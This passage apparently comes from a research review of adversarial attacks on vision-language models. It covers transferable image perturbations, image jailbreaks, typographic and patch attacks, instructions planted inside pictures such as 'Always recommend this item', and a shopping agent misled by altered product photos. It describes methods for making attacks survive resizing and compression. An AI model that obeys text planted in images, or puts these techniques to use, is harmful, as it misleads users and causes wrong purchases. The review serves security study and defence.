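Newer and more capable models are evidently not always harder to fool. The original M-Attack appears in both papers with the same average perturbation size, so the attack probably didn't change much. Its success rate against OpenAI's models fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, while against Anthropic's it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges differed between the papers, but the share of answers with at least one keyword also fell for OpenAI's models and rose for Anthropic's.

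Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to help much either. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pictures with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about images. In some cases o3 detected suspicious patterns in the picture but still described the attacker's target in its final answer. Li and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which is that the reasoning takes place in text, after the image encoder has produced misleading features.

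Xu, Dai and colleagues went further and looked for a single perturbation that works on many pictures. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses one public CLIP model as its only surrogate, and its target is a phrase rather than a picture. They report success rates of up to 84% on image search engines, including Google's and Baidu's, and up to 80% on vision-language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. ("Up to" means that these are the best cases, not averages.)

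### Why several surrogates and several views help

Li and colleagues report that M-Attack's results fell by about 40% when they replaced its ensemble with a single surrogate. A surrogate's gradient partly reflects features that most encoders respond to and partly reflects peculiarities of that surrogate. Averaging over several surrogates keeps the shared features and cancels many of the peculiarities.

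Zhao and colleagues took two overlapping crops of one picture and compared the gradients in the area they shared. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap was less than 80% of the combined area. They trace this to the way CLIP's usual encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches. Moving the crop slightly changes which pixels are grouped in each patch, and this changes the gradients throughout the picture. M-Attack uses one crop per step, so consecutive steps change the image in almost unrelated directions.

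M-Attack-V2 averages over several crops at every step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1, averaging over ten crops reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19. Adding more crops can't bring it below 0.1, because averaging doesn't remove what the crops have in common. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, dropping this step lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 57%.

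The same formula suggests why the choice of surrogates matters as well as their number. CLIP models resemble one another, so averaging over them does not remove some of their shared peculiarities. M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-6 Astra rose from 60% to 73% when Zhao and colleagues added a small vision-language model and an encoder trained without text to the surrogates.

### Images meant to change what a model does

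Results are very different when the image has to change the model's behaviour. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that make a model comply with harmful requests. They used the token loss to optimise each image to make harmful answers more likely, then tested it on more than 40 open models with different encoders, language models and training data. They used Claude 3 Opus to judge how harmful and useful the answers were.

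The image always worked on the model it was made for, within 500 steps, and it also worked with harmful requests not used in the optimisation. It had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the encoder or the language model. One image optimised against eight models together could jailbreak all eight, in about as many steps as a single model took, but it failed on every model outside the group.

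Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to make transfer as easy as possible. They took models that had started from the same encoder, the same language model and the same initial weights in the connection between them:

- If the target's training had included extra data, its harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model reached 87.5%.
- If the target was a later version of the attacked model, transfer weakened as training went on. After three passes over the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
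- If the target's training had begun with a stage that adjusted only the connection, nothing transferred.

Images made against eight near-copies of a target at once transferred strongly to it, except when the target had gone through that extra training stage. Few attackers have that many near-copies of a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues say a better optimisation method might have changed their findings, and they don't claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible.

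### What explains the difference?

A larger budget can't explain why M-Attack transfers and the jailbreak images don't, because M-Attack's budget is the smaller one. Schaeffer and colleagues describe each colour value in the jailbreak images as free to take any of its 256 levels, whereas M-Attack may change it by at most 16.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that their images failed to transfer because the attack had so many possible images to choose from. A 512 × 512 image allows about 10^1,900,000 different pictures, while a typical text attack chooses among about 10^100 strings. The search can therefore easily find an image that works on the attacked models and no others, which would also explain why eight models were as easy to jailbreak as one. But the number of possibilities isn't a sufficient explanation, because M-Attack finds perturbations that transfer even though a 224 × 224 image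 with a budget of 16/255 still allows more than 10^228,000 of them.

The number of surrogates doesn't explain the difference either, since M-Attack used three and Schaeffer and colleagues used up to eight. The kind of surrogate might, because M-Attack uses only encoders. Its perturbations can't exploit a particular language model or the way that model connects to its encoder, whereas the jailbreak images were optimized on complete models and could exploit both.

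The judges set different standards. A caption can count as a success for M-Attack if it roughly resembles the target's caption, and only 13% of GPT-4o's answers matched every keyword. A stricter judge would narrow the gap. But leniency alone doesn't produce a high score, since AttackVLM scored 3% or less under the same standard. The jailbreak images failed even on a graded scale that would have shown partial success.

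That leaves the attack's goal as the most likely cause. M-Attack changes what the picture seems to show. Any good encoder has to distinguish a dog from a bus, and the rest of the model has learned to describe images from the encoder's output, so the attack uses the target model's normal abilities. A jailbreak image has to produce vectors that override the language model's training, and these vectors may not work on another language model.

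*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. Suppose a model computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. A second model gives the same output for every input, but its representation is a rotated version of the first model's. An attack on the input therefore does the same harm to both models. An attack that adds a vector directly to the first model's representation may not work on the second, because the rotation changes which direction is harmful.

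For a random rotation in H dimensions, the harm to the second model, as a share of the harm to the first, has an average size of about

√(2/(πH))

and is as likely to help the second model as to hurt it. With 5,120 dimensions, the length of a picture vector in the larger LLaVA-1.5, the average is about 1%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture is more like the second kind of attack, because a language model receives it as vectors that no text could produce. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar picture vectors after the projection. When they skipped the encoder and projection and optimised those vectors directly on the language model, the attacks did transfer. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that an extra training stage for the connection was enough to stop transfer.

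A picture is still an input, so by the same proof, two models that gave the same answer to every picture would share every adversarial picture. Jailbreak images fail to transfer because real models differ, but the theory doesn't predict which differences matter for which goal. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their similarity measures are heuristic.

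The attack's goal also explains why a shared encoder helped in one study and not in the other. The images made against OpenFlamingo only had to make LLaVA's captions wrong, and corrupted image features do that with any language model. The jailbreak images had to produce a particular effect after the projection, which a shared encoder doesn't guarantee.

A direct test would keep the surrogates, budget and target models the same and change only the attack's goal. It would compare images that imitate another picture with images that must produce a given behaviour. The studies described here also differ in their surrogates, budgets and target models, so the goal remains the best explanation but is unproven.

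### Resizing, compression and an unknown prompt

In a transfer attack, the picture may pass through a website, a messaging app and the provider's own software before it reaches the encoder. The attacker has to guess these steps and can't compute exact gradients through them.

Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine patterns but not changes that shift the pixel values across a whole area in the same direction. Patterns that look like parts of another picture are therefore more likely to survive than patterns that look like noise.

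Enlarging a picture averages its pixels less but changes how it lines up with the encoder's grid. If the software enlarges a 224-pixel picture to 336 pixels, a 14-pixel patch covers only 9.3 of the original pixels. Zhao and colleagues found that even a small shift made the gradients almost unrelated, which suggests that alignment can matter a lot. Random crops during the search prepare the perturbation for many alignments. Li and colleagues found that rotating and shifting the picture also gave decent results, while random colour changes did not.

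JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for fine patterns. Suppose the step size is 20 and an attack adds a fine pattern that was absent from the original picture. Rounding removes the pattern if its strength is 8, but raises it to 20 if its strength is 12. Compression therefore tends to erase weak, fine perturbations, and should weaken attacks at 4/255 more than attacks at 16/255. This may partly explain why transfer rates fall so steeply at small budgets, although a perturbation tuned to a different encoder would be less effective even without compression.

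The success rates on commercial models already include the effects of any processing the providers apply. Ordinary resizing and compression don't stop these attacks at 16/255, but we can't tell from the rates how many more pictures would have worked without them. UnivIntruder varies the scale, rotation and position of its pictures during the search to help them survive such changes. Its developers invite readers to test the attack with a screenshot of an example, provided the screenshot is at least 256 pixels in size.

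Not knowing the prompt is often less of an obstacle for an attacker than not knowing the model, because the image encoder in a model like LLaVA gives the same output for an image whatever the question. Even the jailbreak images, which depend on the language model, worked with new requests on the models they were made for. PDA, a defence by Xu and colleagues, rewords the prompt on the assumption that many adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary, where different wording can restore the right answer. That is more plausible for an image tuned to one question and one answer than for an image that imitates another picture.

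The wording of the question can still matter when it concerns a detail. In M-Attack's tests, the model is asked to describe the picture, which suits an attack on the overall content. A question about the number on a bus directs the model to a few patches, which an attack on the embedding of the whole picture may have changed less. FOA-Attack also matches the patch vectors, so it may do better on such questions, but a success rate measured on descriptions doesn't show whether it does.

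## Which real threats does a pixel limit leave out?

A real attacker doesn't have to stay within ε. Researchers chose the limit so they could compare attacks and defences, but someone who wants a model to fail can use any picture that works. How useful a robustness score is for judging security depends on whether attackers have their own reasons to keep their changes small.

### Who needs an invisible change?

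Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that hardly any real attacker has to stay within a pixel limit. They sorted attackers by the inputs they can use and looked for real situations in which each kind of attack would make sense.

| What the attacker can use | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
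| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries certain content | Sending spam as an image |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only the first row resembles a limit on ε. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they put up with cropping or a recording filmed off a television. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

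Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that attackers may be able to use a less noticeable change for longer or deny having made it. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one.

Papers on defences often use the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Anyone can cause that error without knowing machine learning, by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

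The L∞ norm is also a crude measure of what people notice. If a picture of black letters on white paper shifts one pixel sideways, hardly anyone will see the difference, but colour values at the edges of the letters change by 255 steps, more than 60 times what a budget of 4/255 allows.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made the related argument that attackers in practice use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial inputs.

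### The case for testing small budgets

A small budget is still useful as a minimum test. Let S be the set of all pictures an attacker could really use. If S contains every picture within ε of the original, then

robust accuracy over S ≤ robust accuracy within ε

A model that keeps 3% accuracy at 4/255 can do no better against an attacker who may also add stickers and text. A high score doesn't show that the model would withstand that attacker, because it may fail on changes outside the pixel limit. The limit is also precise, so two teams can test the same set of changes. Requiring that an image look genuine to a person is closer to what many attackers need, but much harder to turn into a test.

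The inequality doesn't apply to every attacker. Someone who can only put a sticker on a wall can't set individual colour values, so their S leaves out most of the pictures within ε. A low score at 4/255 therefore doesn't prove that stickers will work.

Schlarmann and colleagues describe a third party who spreads altered pictures on the web to defraud or misinform users who show them to a model. This attacker has reason to keep the changes small, because a user who notices something odd may distrust the answer. In most jailbreaks, the user is the attacker and has nobody to hide the changes from, so researchers studying jailbreaks often allow much larger changes.

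This is a good reason to care about small changes, but they don't have to be invisible, because the user usually sees only the altered picture and has no original to compare it with. The attacker can also choose a photograph in which changes are hard to see, or add a caption or watermark that looks as if it belongs there. The picture only has to look ordinary, which puts this attacker in the third row of the table.

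Such attacks mostly succeeded again at 8/255 in Malik and colleagues' tests, so Schlarmann and colleagues go too far when they write that the attacks "are no longer possible" once their robust encoder replaces the original CLIP.

### Misleading text

An attacker can mislead a model by putting text in an image, without searching for a perturbation. If someone sticks a label reading "dog" on a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a dog. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) reviews this weakness in CLIP and predicts that models using CLIP's encoder, such as LLaVA, will share it.

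*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that gave a direct comparison between text and PGD. In it, 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about a driving scene from six camera images. The final round used 200 scenes and two models, one of which the teams did not know.

A language model marked each answer from 0 to 100. With G for that mark, S for the average similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures, and n for the number of characters added to the question, the attacker's score was the average of

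(100 − G) · S · 0.99ⁿ

Both S and 0.99ⁿ are at most 1, so the average mark can't be higher than 100 minus the attacker's score. The last column of this table uses that bound.

| Attack | Score | Average mark for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.71 | 63 |
| Six visible phrases on each picture | 60.63 | at most 39 |
| PGD at up to 32/255, with short additions to the questions | 75.93 | at most 24 |
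| Visible meaningless strings and local blur | 76.63 | at most 23 |

The attack in the second row used no gradients. A language model wrote short phrases about objects, risks and driving behaviour, based on each scene's questions and correct answers. The researchers then printed the phrases in small white letters at random positions in the picture. The boxes around the phrases took up less than 8% of each picture on average.

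The winning team used visible strings and blur, and scored within 0.7 points of a team that used PGD at eight times the usual budget of 4/255. That gap means little, because scores could vary slightly between evaluations of the same entry. The winners had no access to the target models' gradients. They tested their strings on a substitute model and improved them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and changes them at random.

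Their local tests suggest that the meaning of the text did not cause the damage. With the same blur, answers got an average mark of 64.4 when the pictures contained meaningful words, 58.3 with random strings and 54.4 with optimised strings. These strings may have acted more like visual clutter than false labels.

The results are weaker evidence of what would happen on a real street, because the teams added the text digitally to the pictures from all six cameras, which nobody could do with a sticker or a poster. When the team with the phrases put fewer of them on the four side views, its score fell from 59.30 to 41.17, not far above the score without an attack. Each figure comes from a single submission, but the drop suggests that a sign only one camera sees could have much less effect.

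#### Do robust encoders resist text?

The best evidence on this comes from *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading text, the robust encoders classified only 31.6% correctly, fewer than standard CLIP. Heat maps of the picture areas that most influenced the models showed that robust encoders spread their attention more evenly than CLIP but still responded to the text.

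This result makes sense for FARE, which is trained to reproduce the original CLIP's embeddings of clean pictures. If a clean picture contains a misleading label, FARE learns to reproduce CLIP's mistake.

Defending against text in pictures needs a different method. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the attention heads in CLIP that carry information about text to the vector for the whole picture, and switches them off. This improved accuracy on ImageNet pictures with added text by up to 22.06%, and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures. The method suits tasks that don't require reading, such as diagnosing skin lesions, but would be a poor choice for a model that has to read receipts. It also may not be enough to protect LLaVA, which takes patch vectors rather than the whole-picture vector.

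### Patches and printed attacks

A patch attack leaves most of the picture alone and changes one small area without limit. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers about 2% of a 336 × 336 picture, but each of its 7,500 colour values can move across the whole scale. The search is almost the same as in PGD. With M equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, the attacked picture is

z = (1 − M) · x + M · p

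The attacker updates only the patch p and skips the projection onto the ε-ball.

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) cites a 2024 robotics experiment in which a small patch in the camera's view reduced the robot's task success to 0%. There is no particular reason to expect adversarial training at 4/255 to protect against such a patch, because the encoder isn't trained on patches. Jia and colleagues did not include patches in their tests of robust encoders.

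The printer, lighting, angle and camera can easily change a printed attack's colour values by more than 4 steps, so the attacker also needs a pattern that works under many conditions. Averaging the gradient over random changes in brightness, size and position helps, as it does against a randomised defence.

Small perturbations sometimes survive being printed and photographed. When Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM, they also printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and many of the photographs still fooled the classifier. FGSM's images survived this better than BIM's, even though BIM is the stronger attack on digital images, so a ranking of attacks by white-box success can be wrong for printed ones.

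A handwritten label is simpler and doesn't depend on fine detail. One test set has 171 photographs of everyday objects with misleading words on sticky notes. RTA-100 also contains such photographs. Jia and colleagues say that its text is physically attached to the objects, but *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) calls it a mixture of synthetic and real-world images. The 31.6% may therefore not reflect physical attacks alone.

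### Instructions inside a picture

A picture can also contain written instructions. A product photograph might include the words "Always recommend this item", and a shopping assistant might follow them. The model reads the picture correctly but wrongly treats a stranger's words as if they came from the user.

Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't address that mistake, because legible letters don't depend on the fine perturbations that adversarial training defends against. A robust encoder might happen to help if it is bad at recognizing text, but that would also make it less useful.

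The driving competition measured something close to this. The team that used phrases scored 53.38 when it used only phrases about risks and driving behaviour, and 44.62 when the phrases resembled names of objects. When it added cues to the questions instead of the pictures, it scored 37.84, barely more than without an attack. The scoring rule accounts for part of that difference, since adding 20 characters reduces a score by 18%. The phrases were hints rather than commands, so the experiment doesn't show how often a driving model would obey an instruction.

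Robust encoders can reduce harmful outputs when the attack relies on pixel perturbations, but they don't prevent all of them.

### Natural variation

A model can also fail on pictures that nobody has altered. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs chosen because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong, though people recognise them about 90% of the time. In Jia and colleagues' tests, robust CLIP encoders classified 34.17% of them correctly, fewer than standard CLIP did.

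Jia and colleagues also used an image generator to make pictures of animals in unusual situations, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. Standard CLIP classified only 38.25% of these correctly. The test is called "natural", but a genetic algorithm had searched for prompts whose pictures fooled a classifier. The result therefore shows that such pictures exist but doesn't measure how often a user would come across them.

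SigLIP2, a family of encoders with a different training loss and data, was the most robust overall in these tests. Jia and colleagues suggest its training data may be the reason. They conclude that adversarial fine-tuning against synthetic perturbations does not carry over well to natural variation and can make models more vulnerable to it.

Their evidence supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. They compared families of models rather than matched pairs, so differences in size could explain some of the gap between standard and robust CLIP. FARE and TeCoA also lose accuracy on many ordinary datasets, so their lower scores on unusual photographs may partly reflect this general loss. Whatever the cause, a robust encoder may cause more errors than it prevents if its input pictures will vary a lot and few people have a reason to attack it.

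### A shopping agent under attack

A wrong caption does little harm if a person notices the mistake, but the harm can be greater when a model acts on its own. Paredes La Torre built an online shop in which a model received screenshots of the page, chose a product and clicked on it. The attacker could alter one product picture by up to 16/255.

The tests used the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with 630 trials for each condition. BIM and PGD used the weights of the model under attack. The third attack needed only four public CLIP encoders. It adjusted coarse and fine patterns in the picture, rather than individual pixels, to push the picture's embedding away from the original.

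| Attack | LLaVA, attack success | Above LLaVA's normal error rate | Qwen2.5-VL, attack success | Above Qwen's normal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 52.6% | 42.8 points | 6.5% | 4.8 points |
| PGD | 53.8% | 44.0 points | 7.7% | 6.0 points |
| CLIP-based attack | 66.9% | 57.1 points | 15.5% | 13.8 points |

The success rates equal 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Without an attack, LLaVA failed in 9.8% of trials and Qwen in 1.7%. The rates also seem to count any wrong purchase, although the study defines success as buying the attacker's product. In one example, the user asks for trousers and the agent picks a golf bag instead of the attacker's sweatshirt. A dishonest seller would earn nothing from that mistake, though it might satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt purchases.

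The CLIP-based attack is less of a black-box attack on LLaVA than it seems, because one of the four encoders it uses is the same type as LLaVA's. Anyone can download that encoder, so an attacker could realistically have this access. Against Qwen, which has a different encoder, it was a true transfer attack.

Qwen did better against these three attacks, and Paredes La Torre concludes that it is much more robust. But an attack without Qwen's weights succeeded twice as often as PGD with full access, which is one sign that the white-box search was too weak. PGD's 7.7% is therefore weak evidence of what a better white-box attack could do.

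#### What surrounds the model

A $100 spending limit would have stopped either model from buying the attacker's $7,400 sweatshirt, however weak its encoder. A screen asking the user to confirm the product and price would have stopped many other purchases. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, whereas in practice it is part of a larger system.

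A simple estimate of the harm is

number of attempts × success rate × share that safeguards miss × cost of each error

If 100,000 agents visit a shop and one altered picture makes 1% of them buy the wrong thing, the result is 1,000 wrong purchases, a serious problem even though the model is right 99% of the time. A confirmation step that catches nine in ten of these would leave 100. An encoder that cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% would have the same effect, but the confirmation step also works against misleading text, patches and ordinary mistakes.

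(Users who confirm every purchase without looking would make that step much less useful.)

Sellers have a motive to manipulate such systems. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked product rankings made by vision-language models. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes using APGD to change product pictures within an L∞ limit to influence agents that use a computer for someone. But sellers control their own listings, so they can replace the whole picture, as long as the new one attracts customers and passes the shop's checks. A flattering photograph or a false description may be less work than a perturbation.

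### What is known about real incidents

Good evidence shows that people outside research try to fool systems that process pictures, and the known cases mostly involve obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues mention pirates who hid films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright filter, and spammers who designed images to avoid detection. Neither group needed to keep pixel values within a few steps of those in an original picture.

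There is less evidence on gradient-based attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. Their case studies concern phishing, and their material includes 100 web pages and the entries to a 2021 contest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, but it relies on the same earlier work and does not search for new cases.

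It also argues that real attackers can't see the gradients of the system they are attacking. This argument is more convincing for network security than for vision-language models, since many companies use encoders that anyone can download. Transfer attacks have also improved a lot since 2022, and agents that shop or browse the web give attackers more to gain.

The 2022 finding doesn't rule out that someone has since used a small perturbation against a deployed vision-language model. Checking would require searching more recent incident records, and the search could still miss cases, because a victim may take the wrong answer for an ordinary mistake and a perturbation that works as intended gives nobody a reason to inspect the picture.
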